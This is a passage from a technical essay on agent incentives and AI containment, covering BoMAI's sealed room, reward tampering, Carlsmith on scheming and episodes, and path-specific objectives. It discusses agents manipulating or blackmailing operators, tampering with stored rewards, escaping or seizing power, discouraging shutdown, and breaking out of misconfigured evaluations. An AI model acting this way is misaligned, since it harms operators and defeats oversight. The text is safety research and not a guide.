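The time steps must also be short enough that an influence cannot leave the domain and return within one step. If each step lasts a day, a message the controller sends in the morning can reach the manager and get the power restored, warming the room before the next step begins. Pr(*i*′ | *i*, *w*, *a*) then covers this whole route in a single step, so the condition holds even though the controller still gains from writing to the manager. With hourly steps, the power supply would be a separate outside influence on the room, and the condition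 would correctly fail.

### Outside values that have not occurred

The transition condition must hold for every value of *s* that the agent could bring about, including values that have never occurred. Suppose the designers have records of 1,000 nights, all with the power on. The records don't show that warmth depends on power, because the power never varied. A model fitted to them could leave the power out and satisfy the condition, even though other models would fit the records equally well. If the manager starts cutting the power the following winter, the controller will again gain 0.19 by writing.

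A single power cut in the records might not be enough to reveal the problem. The method that Dietterich and colleagues developed for finding exogenous variables requires only that the estimated conditional mutual information be below a small threshold, rather than exactly zero. This quantity measures how much one variable reveals about another, on average, when a third is already known. Suppose the power failed on one night in 1,000, and the room was cold that night and warm on all the others. The power then completely determines whether the room is warm, but the mutual information between them is only about 0.011 bits, so a test with a threshold of 0.02 bits would miss the dependence. The average gives little weight to rare conditions, even though an agent may be able to make them common.

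*Reinforcement Learning with Exogenous States and Rewards* (2023), a later paper on the same approach, sets out how much exploration a guarantee would need. The agent would have to visit every state and try every action, and the guarantee no longer applies once the agent's policy stops being fully random. Exploring this much can be unsafe. To learn what would happen if the controller talked the manager into rewiring the building, someone would have to let it try or rewire the building themselves. Designers can run some tests safely, such as cutting the power for one night, but only for changes they have thought of.

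Even complete data would not settle every causal question. The causal conclusions that the same paper draws from statistical independence depend on an assumption called faithfulness. This assumption rules out cases in which one variable affects another but the effects happen to cancel out, so the data show no connection.

### Effects that cancel exactly

Such a balance can also remove an incentive while leaving the route in place. Suppose the domain contains two rooms and a heater with output *H*, and the utility is the sum of the rooms' temperatures, measured from some baseline. A damper in the corridor, which is outside the domain, moves heat from the second room to the first. If *O* is how far the damper is open, then

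*I*₁ = 2*O* + *H*

*I*₂ = −2*O*

*U* = *I*₁ + *I*₂ = *H*.

If the controller can open the damper, two outside routes run from its decision through *O* to the utility, one through each room. Suppose decision 1 turns on the heater and opens the damper (*H* = *O* = 1), and decision 0 does neither. Decision 1 gives room temperatures of 3 and −2 and a utility of 1. If the damper had stayed shut, the temperatures would have been 1 and 0, and the utility would still have been 1. The controller therefore has no instrumental control incentive on the damper, but it does have one on each room's temperature separately. For example, if the second room had stayed at 0 while the first reached 3, the utility would have been 3.

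This is a false alarm of the path criterion, like the backup generator. It also shows that neither sufficient condition is necessary, because nothing holds the damper fixed and the rooms depend on it.

But the balance is fragile. If the second room loses only 1.9 units of warmth instead of 2, then *U* = *H* + 0.1*O*, and opening the damper is worth 0.1. More generally, if it loses *b* units, then

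*U* = *H* + (2 − *b*)*O*,

and the incentive disappears only when *b* is exactly 2. A nearly perfect balance does not guarantee a small incentive, since the stakes also depend on how far the agent can push the variable. If the controller could raise *O* to 50, a coefficient of 0.1 would be worth 5, five times as much as the heater.

The balance in this example depends on all the heat that leaves one room entering the other, so a leaky duct would upset it. Rooms of different sizes would upset it too, because the same heat warms a small room more than a large one. The controller would also have a reason to move heat between the rooms if its utility counted how many were warm instead of adding up their temperatures.

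### Approximate screening off

Real domains are likely to satisfy the transition condition only approximately. Small departures from it can build up, because an error at one step carries over into every later step and can affect the reward there. The total effect on reward can therefore grow with the square of the number of steps.

The bound that Congeduti and colleagues prove for planning in a small model has this form. An agent that plans with imperfect predictions of the outside influence loses at most

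2*h*² · *m* · δ

compared with the best possible policy. Here *h* is the number of steps, *m* is the largest reward in any step, and δ is the greatest error in the predictions, measured by adding up the absolute differences in probability.

This bounds the loss from planning with a wrong model, which differs from the instrumental control incentive defined earlier. But suppose the small model treats the outside as unresponsive to the agent. An agent that plans with this model sees no benefit in steering the outside, and loses at most 2*h*²*m*δ by using it. So an agent with a correct model could gain at most that much over the first agent by steering the outside.

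The bound is loose. If there are 24 hourly steps with a reward of up to 1 in each, and the model's probability of a power cut is never wrong by more than half a percentage point, then δ = 0.01 and the bound is 11.52. That is almost half of the 24 the controller could earn in total. If δ is 0.05, the bound is 57.6, which exceeds that total and is therefore uninformative.

The error δ is also a worst case over all possible histories, including those that have never occurred. Congeduti and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute the bound for large problems, so they propose estimating a model's quality from its errors on test data. In their experiments, these estimates correlated well with the actual loss. But test data from nights with uninterrupted power would again contain no information about what happens in a power cut.

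Even a tight bound would limit only what the agent could gain, not how much it would do to gain it. If the controller loses nothing by writing to the manager, it will do so for a gain of 0.001 just as it would for 0.19.

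## Sealing the domain physically, and what the agent must believe

A bound on what an agent could gain outside its domain is only as reliable as the predictions behind it. If designers could stop every influence from coming back into the domain, they wouldn't need to predict what happens outside, and the obvious way to try is with physical walls. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) designed a system along these lines in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, or BoMAI. "Myopic" means that it plans no further ahead than the current episode, a limited series of exchanges with a human operator. They extended the work in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021).

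BoMAI is a variant of AIXI, Hutter's theoretical model of a reinforcement learner that considers every computable explanation of what it observes. Cohen and colleagues expect that AIXI would work out that its reward depends on which key someone presses on a certain computer. If it could take over the world to control that key, it would, because it would then get the maximum reward for the rest of its existence. The key may be in one small room, but the agent would still have a reason to control anyone outside the room who could stop it.

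BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with the operator. At each step it prints a short text on a screen, and the operator enters a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. When the operator presses the button to open the room's only door, the computer ends the episode before the door opens, scoring 0 for any remaining steps. The next episode begins when an operator comes in and starts it, which locks the door again.

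Cohen and colleagues argue that no change to the outside world can help BoMAI get the reward it is maximising. Their argument has three premises: BoMAI chooses its actions only to maximise the current episode's reward; its actions cannot affect the outside world until the operator leaves, which ends the episode; and by then the operator has already given all of the episode's rewards.

### What the door adds to the walls

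Let *D*ᵢ be BoMAI's output in episode *i*, *K*ᵢ the state of the room (including the operator), *G*ᵢ the reward the operator gives, and *O*ᵢ the state of the outside world after the episode. The diagram is then

*O*ᵢ₋₁ → *K*ᵢ → *G*ᵢ

*D*ᵢ → *K*ᵢ → *O*ᵢ → *K*ᵢ₊₁ → *G*ᵢ₊₁

Shielding fails because the operator arrives with memories and instructions from outside, and containment fails because the operator leaves remembering what BoMAI has written. But BoMAI's output affects only the later state of the outside world, while the current reward depends only on the earlier one. No outside variable lies between *D*ᵢ and *G*ᵢ, so the domain is closed.

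The walls alone would not achieve this. If BoMAI's utility were *G*ᵢ + *G*ᵢ₊₁, it could use one episode to persuade the operator to send a more generous colleague for the next one, and so increase *G*ᵢ₊₁. The room would be just as well sealed, but BoMAI could increase its utility by a route outside the room, through *O*ᵢ.

A short episode in an unsealed room would also be unreliable, because designers would have to know how quickly the agent's influence on the outside world could come back to affect the room. They don't need to know this when the room is sealed, because scoring stops before any influence can leave, however long the episode lasts.

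Giving an early exit a score of zero can reward BoMAI for answering falsely. Wei Dai gave an example in *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, a 2019 thread in which Michael Cohen offered prizes for objections. An operator lists some symptoms and asks whether they call for emergency treatment. If the true answer is yes, BoMAI gets more reward by saying no, because an operator who leaves for the hospital gives no more reward. Cohen replied that the design suits only tasks that an operator can score without leaving the room.

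### Building the room

In an appendix, Cohen and colleagues design a room that they consider affordable for a nation or a large company. The operator sits in a glass box surrounded by a near-vacuum, a concrete box, a second near-vacuum, and a second concrete box with a Faraday cage, which blocks electromagnetic signals. The computer is in the wall of the inner concrete box, where the operator can read the screen but can't reach the machine.

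The operator types by blocking laser beams that cross the glass box. If the pressure rises in either vacuum, as it would if someone broke the glass, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole structure. One of the beams is the door button. Blocking it disarms the explosives, fills the vacuums with air and unlocks the doors.

The argument for this design depends on three physical assumptions. Information can cross space only through waves in matter, packets of matter, light or gravitational waves. The operator cannot start a nuclear reaction with only their body and clothes, and cannot control the release of any particles with mass that pass through glass.

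The hardest channel to block is the solid support that holds up the glass box, because an operator could send vibrations through it. Cohen and colleagues propose damping the vibrations and then adding enough random noise to mask what remains. They also consider an operator who signals by moving to block neutrinos, but a person blocks only about one every few years.

They claim that the operator could be allowed to send out up to some chosen number of bits, rather than none. A small outward leak would not be enough for the agent to affect its reward through the outside world, because the influence must also return and change the reward before the episode ends. But a working room would need electricity and air, and a computer's power use varies with what it is computing. If someone outside could read that pattern from the power cable and respond by cutting the power, the cable would carry influence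 in both directions.

Most developers test AI systems behind software barriers rather than physical ones, and software barriers are easy to misconfigure. In July 2026, the AI company Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had broken into real organisations' systems during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations, which the designers had believed were sealed off from such systems. A causal diagram of the intended tests would have had no arrow from the models to those organisations, so it could not have revealed the problem. The disclosure is evidence of how well designers know their own boundaries, but it is little evidence of whether the models' goals were local.

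### Which episode the agent maximises over

BoMAI satisfies the premise about current-episode reward by construction. At step *j* of an episode with *m* steps, numbered from 0, it chooses the policy that maximises

E[*r*ⱼ + *r*ⱼ₊₁ + … + *r*ₘ₋₁],

and no reward from a later episode appears in the sum. But nobody could run BoMAI, because it would have to simulate the entire world along with many alternatives. A practical substitute would probably acquire its aims through training, and these might extend beyond the period its designers had in mind.

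Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, distinguishes two meanings of "episode". The intuitive episode is a natural unit the designers choose, such as a game of chess or a conversation. The incentivised episode is the period over which training directly pressures a model to care about the results of its actions. If training responds to what happens a week after an action, the incentivised episode lasts at least a week, even if the designers call each day an episode.

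He illustrates the difference with an agent that chooses each day between taking 1 unit of reward for itself and giving 10 units to the next day's agent. If training counted only the current day's reward, the agent should always take the 1. Krueger and colleagues tested this in 2020. Agents trained with a simple policy-gradient method, which strengthens actions that lead to more reward, learned to take the 1. But some agents trained with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from past rewards, learned to give the 10 units away almost 90% of the time, even though the algorithm gave no weight to future days' rewards.

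Carlsmith's tentative explanation is that Q-learning averages the rewards that followed each action. The agent receives 10 units on most days during a long run of giving, but only 1 unit a day during a long run of taking. Giving therefore has the higher average, even though it never increases the same day's reward.

Selection between agents can have a similar effect. In another of his examples, developers train 1,000 agents on 100 games of StarCraft each and keep the one that does best in the last game. This favours agents that sacrifice earlier games to improve their chances in the last. Likewise, if developers ran several agents in the sealed room and kept the one with the best final episode, they might favour an agent that had used its earlier episodes to influence the operator's life outside.

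Training can also teach a model to care about the distant future without using any information from it. Carlsmith imagines a supervisor who predicts an action's later effects well and bases the reward on those predictions. An operator who rewards a research plan because it seems likely to work would be doing this. The operator makes the prediction inside the room, so the diagram has no route through the outside world. But the model that earns the most reward may be one that tries to make its plans work outside the room.

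Even without such pressure, a model that learns to collect gold coins may want them for all time rather than just during the episode, if both goals earn the same reward in training. The locked door would not correct this. In *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Cohen acknowledged that anyone replacing BoMAI's exhaustive planning with a practical approximation would have to check whether the safety result still held.

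### Given rewards and stored rewards

The premise that the rewards are settled when the door opens has a gap, which Cohen and colleagues found themselves. The computer keeps the rewards in its memory, and memory can change. BoMAI might trick the operator into starting some process outside that later alters the memory, so that the episode's reward reads as the maximum. Let *G* be the reward the operator gives, *A* what the operator does after leaving, and *Z* the reward the memory later holds:

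*D* → *G* → *Z*

*D* → *A* → *Z*

If *G* is BoMAI's utility, the domain is closed. If *Z* is, there is an outside route through *A*.

BoMAI has to learn from experience what determines its reward. It considers a huge number of world-models, each of which assigns probabilities to the observations and rewards that would follow any sequence of actions. It updates the probability of each model by Bayes' rule and plans each episode using the most probable one.

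Suppose nobody has ever tampered with the memory. *G* and *Z* have then always been equal, so a model in which the reward is *G* and one in which it is *Z* have predicted everything equally well. Whatever the data,

Pr(*Z*-model | data) / Pr(*G*-model | data) = Pr(*Z*-model) / Pr(*G*-model).

A thousand more episodes without tampering would leave this ratio unchanged, because the models disagree only about plans that BoMAI has not tried, such as tricking the operator.

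A domain can therefore be closed in the world but not in the agent's model of it. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a reassuring causal influence diagram does not by itself show that an agent will behave well. BoMAI must also believe that it has nothing to gain outside. The agents that attacked Hugging Face made the opposite mistake and acted on a route that did not exist.

One commenter on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* wondered whether the belief might be enough without a working box. Cohen and colleagues build a belief of this kind into one variant of BoMAI, which is scored on how well its text helps the operator predict events. The agent learns the outcomes from a log. It predicts the log's future entries as if its own actions could not affect them, so it sees no benefit in rigging the log. But the variant still needs the box, because the belief covers only the route the designers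 had thought of. Without the box, the agent could still gain by seizing power and replacing the operator with a better forecaster.

### Making models of the outside expensive

Since the data can't distinguish the two models, Cohen and colleagues rely on the prior, the probabilities BoMAI assigns before seeing any data. They want it to favour models in which the outside world doesn't change during an episode. Each world-model is a Turing machine, an idealised computer that follows fixed rules to read and write symbols on tapes. It reads BoMAI's actions from one tape and random bits from another, and writes observations and rewards on a third. It also has two tapes for working memory, one with ℓ cells and one with unlimited length.

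During an episode, the machine can read actions and write rewards, but it cannot move along the unlimited tape. Between episodes, it can use the unlimited tape but cannot write any output.

A model in which the reward is *G* can delay computing what happened in the outside world until the episode ends, when it can use the unlimited tape. A model in which the reward is *Z* has to write the last reward before the episode phase ends, so by then it must have computed what the operator will do outside and whether this will change the memory, using only the limited tape.

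The prior makes this memory expensive. If *S* is the number of internal states in the machine and *N*ₛ the number of machines with that many states, a model's prior probability is proportional to

β^Space / (*S*² · *N*ₛ), where Space = ℓ + log₂ *S* and 0 < β < 1.

With β = 0.1, each additional memory cell makes a model a tenth as probable initially. Cohen and colleagues at first penalised only the length of the limited tape. The 2021 version also penalises the number of internal states, because doubling it gives a machine as much extra memory as one more cell.

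### What makes a model benign

A model outputs symbols, so we cannot ask directly whether something outside the room causes its rewards. Cohen and colleagues instead match each model to a feature of the real world, any quantity between 0 and 1 that depends on the world's state. A model matches a feature if, for every sequence of actions, the model's rewards have the same probabilities as the feature would have in reality. Maximising reward in the model is then equivalent to maximising the feature in the world.

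They call a model benign if it matches some feature that does not depend on any outside event caused by the current episode's actions. If that feature were the agent's utility, the agent could not increase it by causing events outside. The reward the operator gives is such a feature, but the reward later stored in memory is not, because it can depend on those events.

Taken literally, this definition seems too broad, because it requires only that some suitable feature exist. The computer in the room keeps a record of BoMAI's actions, so we could define an artificial feature equal to whatever the *Z*-model would predict from that record. If the model's predictions are deterministic, they match this feature exactly, and the feature depends only on things in the room. The *Z*-model would then count as benign, yet an agent that planned with it would still trick the operator. This is the same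 device as rewriting a distant goal as a score for each action. To exclude it, the definition would need to specify which features count as natural.

### The theorem and its assumption

The safety result also depends on an assumption about memory. Cohen and colleagues assume that if a model that is not benign predicts the results of BoMAI's actual behaviour almost perfectly from some point on, it needs more memory than a model that is accurate about everything, including the results of actions BoMAI never takes. Their intuition is that tracking the room and the outside world takes more memory than tracking the room alone.

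The theorem then says that

Pr(from some episode on, BoMAI's chosen model is always benign) → 1 as β → 0.

The proof relies on two properties of the model BoMAI chooses. The model eventually predicts the results of BoMAI's behaviour almost perfectly, and if β is small enough, it very probably ends up needing no more space than the fully accurate model. By the assumption, a model with both properties must be benign.

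Suppose β is so small that the penalty leaves the accurate model with a thousand times the combined starting probability of all the models that need more space. The data would have to favour those larger models by a factor of a thousand before one of them could overtake it. If the accurate model is true, the chance of this ever happening is at most one in a thousand.

But the right value of β depends on the accurate model, which nobody knows, and it might have to be absurdly small. Suppose the accurate model has a million internal states, and a harmful model has the same tape and one more state. The harmful model's Space is then larger by only about 1.4 millionths of a cell. For the penalty on this difference to make the harmful model a thousand times less probable, β would have to be about 10 to the power of minus two million.

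Such a close rival is plausible, because an accurate model of the room already has to predict an operator who thinks about the outside world. *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* reports that David Krueger won a prize for a comment on an earlier version, about reusing a simulation of human thoughts to simulate future events. If a model can reuse its simulation of the operator's mind to predict what the operator will do after leaving, it could need very little extra memory.

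Cohen and colleagues' evidence for the assumption comes from ten environments in OpenAI Gym, a collection of simulated control tasks. For each environment, they picked the agent with the smallest network from the neural-network agents that scored above the median on a public leaderboard. They measured a network's memory by the width of its widest hidden layer, and an environment's size by the number of dimensions needed to describe its state.

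Networks were mostly wider for larger environments. They were 8 to 24 units wide for the three environments with two to four dimensions, 64 to 128 for the five with six to eleven, and 400 and 1,600 for the two with twenty-four. Cohen and colleagues present this only as a sign that researchers could test the assumption.

This evidence settles very little. The last two environments have the same number of dimensions, but the network for one is four times as wide as the network for the other. The programmers chose the widths and may not have tried to keep them small. Most importantly, these networks choose actions in separate tasks, whereas the assumption concerns models that predict the same room with and without its surroundings. Cohen and colleagues suggest comparing an environment with a larger one that contains it, but they had found no data for such a comparison.

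That comparison would still leave a difficulty, because a harmful model has to be accurate only about what BoMAI actually does. It could save memory by making crude predictions about actions BoMAI never takes, and use some of that memory to represent an outside route.

### Before the limit

The theorem gives no date by which BoMAI becomes safe, and for the period before it does, Cohen and colleagues have only an informal argument. They expect BoMAI to learn early that it gets no more reward once the door opens, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. This would discourage plans to earn reward after the episode, but not plans to alter rewards the computer has already recorded. Ending the episode early sets the remaining rewards to zero, and both models predict this.

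BoMAI learns partly from a human mentor, who is separate from the operator and chooses its actions for whole episodes at a time. The probability of such an episode is

min{1, η · (expected information gain)},

where η is a constant. BoMAI therefore relies on the mentor less and less as it learns, and Cohen and colleagues prove that it eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. In *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Cohen explained that an agent exploring out of its own curiosity would be unsafe, since it might try killing everyone just to find out whether this led to reward. Curiosity would give the agent a reason to act outside the room even if it gained no reward there.

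A harsher memory penalty may prolong this period of learning. Cohen and colleagues prove an upper limit on BoMAI's total use of the mentor, measured by the sum of the squared probabilities. That limit is inversely proportional to the prior probability of the true model. If the true model needs a lot of memory, lowering β reduces its prior probability, which raises the limit and weakens the guarantee.

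The alignment researcher Paul Christiano questioned whether the theorem needed the memory penalty. His argument in *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* concerned an earlier version, but it applies here too. Whenever a false model leads BoMAI to do something that the true model would not recommend, the two models predict different results. The false model then loses probability, so BoMAI can make only finitely many such mistakes and would eventually stop making them even without the penalty.

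Cohen replied that he wanted a result that didn't depend on dangerous behaviour in the meantime. Christiano thought the theorem fell short of this aim, and that other false models like the one about memory could still cause trouble. Cohen maintained that his proof made BoMAI's predictions about untried actions harmless without anyone having to test them. Their disagreement matters because one successful attempt to gain power outside could cause a disaster, and a proof about the limit permits any finite number of attempts.

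Learning from mistakes also works only if the attempts to tamper fail. Cohen and colleagues assume that nobody has tampered with the computer, which they say all results in computer science depend on. But if BoMAI acted on the *Z*-model, it would try to tamper. If an attempt succeeded, the altered rewards would become part of the record from which BoMAI learns. The *Z*-model would have predicted them and the *G*-model would not, so BoMAI would become more confident in the model that led it to tamper.

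### Influence over the operator

The operator is inside the room, so BoMAI has an incentive to control what the operator thinks even if the domain is perfectly closed. Wei Dai objected to calling such an agent "benign" because it might manipulate the operator's mind to get the maximum reward. The paper's later title describes the agent only as "unambitious".

Cohen and colleagues consider blackmail a more serious concern than simple deception. BoMAI could threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gave it a high reward. It would have no reason to cancel the threat afterwards, because it doesn't care what happens outside.

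They give two reasons for thinking that this is not extremely dangerous. BoMAI can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving, so the operator could prevent the damage by doing nothing outside. And a threat of global catastrophe would probably not be the most credible threat available.

The causal diagram supports part of this reply. The reward depends on whether the operator believes the threat during the episode, not on whether the damage happens later, so BoMAI has an incentive to make the threat convincing but none to carry it out. But doing nothing is harder than it sounds, because the operator may not know which actions would cause the damage, and people would use BoMAI because they wanted to act on its answers.

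To catch ordinary deception, Cohen and colleagues suggest using later episodes to check earlier answers. If a proposal turned out to be faulty, the operators could return with a new one and ask BoMAI for the best argument that it would fail. They also describe a version in which two agents debate in front of the operator and both lose if the door opens early. Christiano remained concerned that the method would produce answers that look good to a human rather than answers that are good. He thought people who relied on it would soon fall behind those with less restricted AI advisers.

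### Choices as evidence about the outside

An agent may also act as if it could influence something its decision does not affect. Suppose the developers tested an identical copy of the agent in another room yesterday. If the copy wrote an honest report, the developers told today's operator to add 1 to the agent's score. Today the agent can write an honest report or a flattering one, and flattery adds 0.2 to its score. Whichever it chooses, there is a 90% chance that the copy made the same choice.

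The copy's choice is already in the past, so the agent cannot change it. Flattery therefore raises the agent's score by 0.2 whatever the copy did. But the agent's choice is also evidence about the copy's:

E[*U* | honest] = 0.9 × 1 = 0.9

E[*U* | flattering] = 0.1 × 1 + 0.2 = 0.3

An agent that follows evidential decision theory will write the honest report, because that option has the best expected result given that the agent has chosen it. The agent gives up 0.2 for what looks like influence over a choice its copy made yesterday in another room. The diagram has no directed path from the agent's decision to the copy's choice, because both come from the program that the agent and its copy share. The domain is closed, and the agent has no instrumental control incentive on the copy's choice.

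In this example, the extra link favours honesty, but it could equally favour something harmful. Whether a trained system would act on such links seems to depend on how developers train it. As Carlsmith understands them, some reinforcement learning methods work like causal decision theory, which counts only what an action causes. They strengthen the actions that earned more reward within an episode, but not whatever led the agent to start in a good episode. He is unsure of the details, though, and the Q-learning agents that gave away their reward appear to have learned from such a correlation.

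BoMAI's world-models take its actions as inputs, so it does not ordinarily treat a choice as evidence about the past. But if BoMAI and a copy had always behaved alike, a model in which BoMAI's own action determined the operator's instructions would fit the data as well as the true one. The penalty on memory might even favour this false model, since it would not need memory to track the copy.

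## Changing the objective so that outside routes do not count

Few useful systems could do their work in complete isolation. Designers can instead leave the outside routes open and change how they score the agent, so that nothing it gains by those routes counts. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt wrote in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* that it is "not enough to simply pick a reward function" that leaves out the outside variables. The room controller's utility did not include the power supply, yet influence over the supply was worth 0.19.

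### Scoring an action against a default

Their remedy is a path-specific objective, which counts only the effects of an action that travel along chosen causal paths. The designers choose the variables *Z* that the agent should not use as a means to its goal, and a default action *d*₀. They then score each action by the utility it would bring if *Z* took the values it would have had under the default, while everything else responded to the action itself:

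score(*d*) = E[*U*(*d*, *Z*(*d*₀))].

This is the same kind of nested counterfactual that defines the instrumental control incentive, but here it is the quantity the agent maximises.

The incentive disappears because no action can change *Z*(*d*₀). An agent that maximises the score behaves as if it were maximising ordinary utility in a diagram with no arrows into *Z* from its decision or from anything its decision affects. That diagram has no directed path from the decision through *Z*, so by Theorem 18 the agent has no instrumental control incentive on any variable in *Z*. The same result follows from the definition of the incentive, since under the new objective *Z* does not depend on what the agent decides.

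For the room, let *Z* be the power supply and let decision 0, sending no message, be the default. The power is then on for the same eighty days in a hundred whatever the controller does. Decisions 0 and 1 both score 0.80, because decision 1 loses the 0.19 of its ordinary 0.99 that came from affecting the power. The controller is now indifferent about writing to the manager, so it might still write. But a penalty of even 0.001 per message is enough to stop it, whereas the ordinary controller would keep writing unless the penalty exceeded 0.19.

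The same method works for the off switch. In the earlier example, the controller's reassuring message to the caretaker raised the probability of a warm room from 0.80 to 0.90. If the designers score both options as if the message had no effect on the switch, both score 0.80. The caretaker can still turn the controller off when she sees it do something alarming, which she could not do with a timer on the switch.

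The designers must include at least one variable from every outside route. If they include the power supply but omit the tenant who opens the window, the controller still gains by persuading her that the air is fine.

### Using an accident without causing one

In *Path-Specific Objectives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt illustrate the objective with a small simulated world in which an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of only 1, because the ice cream melts on the way. The short path gives a reward of 10, but a person is standing on it, and trying to use it while he is there achieves nothing. The agent can also push him into the river, which gives no reward but clears the path.

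An ordinary agent pushes him in and takes the short path, for a total of 10. For the modified agent, *Z* is the person's position, which the objective treats as staying where it is now. Pushing him and then trying the short path therefore scores 0, while the long path scores 1, so the agent takes the long path. (Delay costs nothing in these payoffs, so pushing him and then taking the long path would also score 1. As in the room, a small cost would be needed to rule out the pointless push.)

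The agent still responds to where the person actually is. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt also tried a version that acts at random a tenth of the time and so occasionally pushes him into the river by accident. When the agent next chooses after an accidental push, he is already in the river, so the short path scores 10 and the agent takes it. This version scores 1.43 on average. Subtracting 11 for each push lowers its score to 0.9, compared with −1 for the ordinary agent and 1 for a modified agent that never acts at random.

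This flexibility is often desirable. A room controller should use the power when the manager restores it for his own reasons. But a path-specific objective gives the agent no more reason to pull the person out of the river than to push him in.

### Recommendations that change their users

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied a more realistic case, a system that recommends news articles and tries to predict which ones users will click. It can improve its predictions by learning what users like, or by changing users to make them easier to predict. The second is an example of auto-induced distributional shift, their term for an algorithm changing its own future inputs.

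An incentive to do this can exist without affecting behaviour. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden if a learner would not learn to act on it even with unlimited training, for example because the learner sees only the immediate result of each action. Changing the training method can then cause the learner to act on the incentive. The Q-learning agents in the previous section, which gave up immediate reward although they were meant to maximise only that, are from this study.

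In one of Krueger and colleagues' simpler tests, a model predicts two random numbers that average zero. If it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes easier to predict at the next step, so the model can accept an error now to reduce a later one. Models trained in the ordinary way almost never did this. They often did when the researchers added population-based training with a large population, which trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The measure of success had not changed, but the selection favoured learners whose earlier predictions had made their later ones easier.

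They then simulated a news site on which seeing an article always makes users more interested in its topic, and users who like what they see return more often. Population-based training made the recommenders accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests drift faster and further. The extra drift appeared only with recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that weaker ones could not exploit the chance to change users' interests.

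Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by moving each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that any benefit from a learner's changes would go to another learner. This method, called context swapping, worked well in the simple tests but not on the news site.

In *Path-Specific Objectives* (2022), Farquhar, Carey and Everitt tested a path-specific objective on the same simulated site, with 10 types of user, 10 types of article and 100 random seeds. They defined *Z* as the users' interests but not their loyalty, assuming that a site may fairly win loyalty by providing a good service. The population-based training compared recommenders by the score each would have had if users' interests had followed a default course.

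Users' interests drifted less than under unmodified training. Accuracy was similar, and loyalty changed about as much as before. The extra calculation added less than 15% to training time. Context swapping slowed the drift at first because it slowed learning, but it later improved accuracy and led to more drift overall.

Some drift remained under the path-specific objective, and some occurred even with random recommendations, because in the simulation any article increases interest in its topic. An accurate recommender also tends to show a user the same topics repeatedly, which speeds up the drift whether or not the objective rewards it.

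### Influence without a motive

A path-specific objective therefore makes an agent safe only if its unmotivated influence on *Z* is harmless. *Path-Specific Objectives* calls *Z* "stable" when this holds, and compares it to a puzzle box, which opens easily when pressed in the right places but survives random fumbling. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people already encounter influences in many directions. But they add that if the content that most interests a user would also radicalise them, a recommender designed only to interest them would radicalise them anyway.

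One harmful example shows that a variable is unstable, but it is much harder to show that no ordinary behaviour would do harm. Stability is also a matter of degree, and it could change as an agent becomes more capable or more widely used.

Another problem is that the objective removes the agent's reasons to protect a variable as well as its reasons to exploit it. Suppose that a heater at full strength always warms the room while it has power, but trips the building's supply on half of all nights. At half strength it never trips the supply and keeps the room warm on 90% of nights. An ordinary controller chooses half strength, because full strength would keep the room warm on only 50% of nights. If *Z* is the power supply and the default is to leave the heater off, the modified objective treats the supply as always on, so full strength scores 1 and half strength 0.9. Blackouts don't raise the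 modified controller's score, but they no longer lower it either, so it chooses full strength and blacks out the building on half of all nights.

### Estimating what would have happened

To calculate the score, designers have to know how *Z* would have behaved if the agent had done something else. Experiments usually can't tell them this once an action has effects over more than one time step. Suppose the heater warms the room in the first hour. Some of the warmth lasts until the third hour, and this should count in the controller's favour. But the temperature in the first hour also determines whether the tenants complain, and their complaints lead the manager to restore the power, which should not count:

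*D* → *R*₁ → *R*₃ → *U*

*D* → *R*₁ → *M*₂ → *P*₂ → *R*₃ → *U*

To score running the heater against a default of leaving it off, the designers need to know what the third-hour temperature would be if the first path responded to a warm room in the first hour and the second path responded to a cold one. No real room can be both warm and cold in the same hour. Even after a thousand trials with the heater on and a thousand with it off, they would not know how the outcome with the heater on is related to the outcome with it off on the same day.

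In a simulation, designers can avoid this problem by running the same day twice with the same random events. They record the manager's actions and the power supply in the default run, then reuse both in the other run. Outside a simulation, they need further assumptions or an approximation.

*Path-Specific Objectives* offers three ways to choose the assumed course of *Z*. The designers can simulate how *Z* would develop if the agent followed some trusted policy, use a rule of thumb for how *Z* usually changes, or assume that it stays as it is. All three reduced drift by similar amounts on the simulated news site, where simulating a policy of random recommendations did slightly better than the others. This is encouraging, but the experimenters knew exactly how articles changed users' interests. A real company would first need a way to measure those interests, and would then have to estimate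 how articles change them.

Whichever method designers use, the estimate must not depend on what the agent does. If they estimated the "default" power supply from tonight's meter readings, the controller could improve its score by writing to the manager beforehand, and the incentive would return.

A poorly chosen default can also make an agent less competent. Suppose the controller can heat the room early. This keeps the room comfortable through a power cut but makes it too hot if no cut comes. The manager cuts the power on twenty nights in a hundred when the heater is in use, but on sixty when it isn't, because he thinks the room is empty. If the default is to leave the heater off, heating early scores 0.6 and heating at the normal time scores 0.4. The controller therefore heats early every night, and the room is comfortable on only twenty nights in a hundred, instead of the eighty it would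 get from heating at the normal time.

### The agent's own behaviour as the default

An older proposal needs no separate default. Taylor (2016), in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, formalised an idea of Chris Olah's for making an agent ignore whatever it achieves through a chosen variable *B*, such as a shutdown button. *B* behaves as it would under the agent's own policy, but the agent evaluates any alternative as if switching to it would leave *B* unchanged. If *d* is the agent's probability distribution over actions and *d*′ an alternative, the alternative is worth

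*v*_d(*d*′) = E[*U*(*C*)],

where *A* ~ *d*, *A*′ ~ *d*′, *B* ~ Pr(*B* | do(*A*)) and *C* ~ Pr(*C* | do(*A*′), do(*B*)).

The outcome *C* thus depends on the alternative action *A*′, but also on a value of *B* produced by the original action *A*. A distribution *d* is optimal if no alternative is worth more than *d* itself. At least one such distribution always exists, though the agent may have to randomise, as in the equilibrium of a game.

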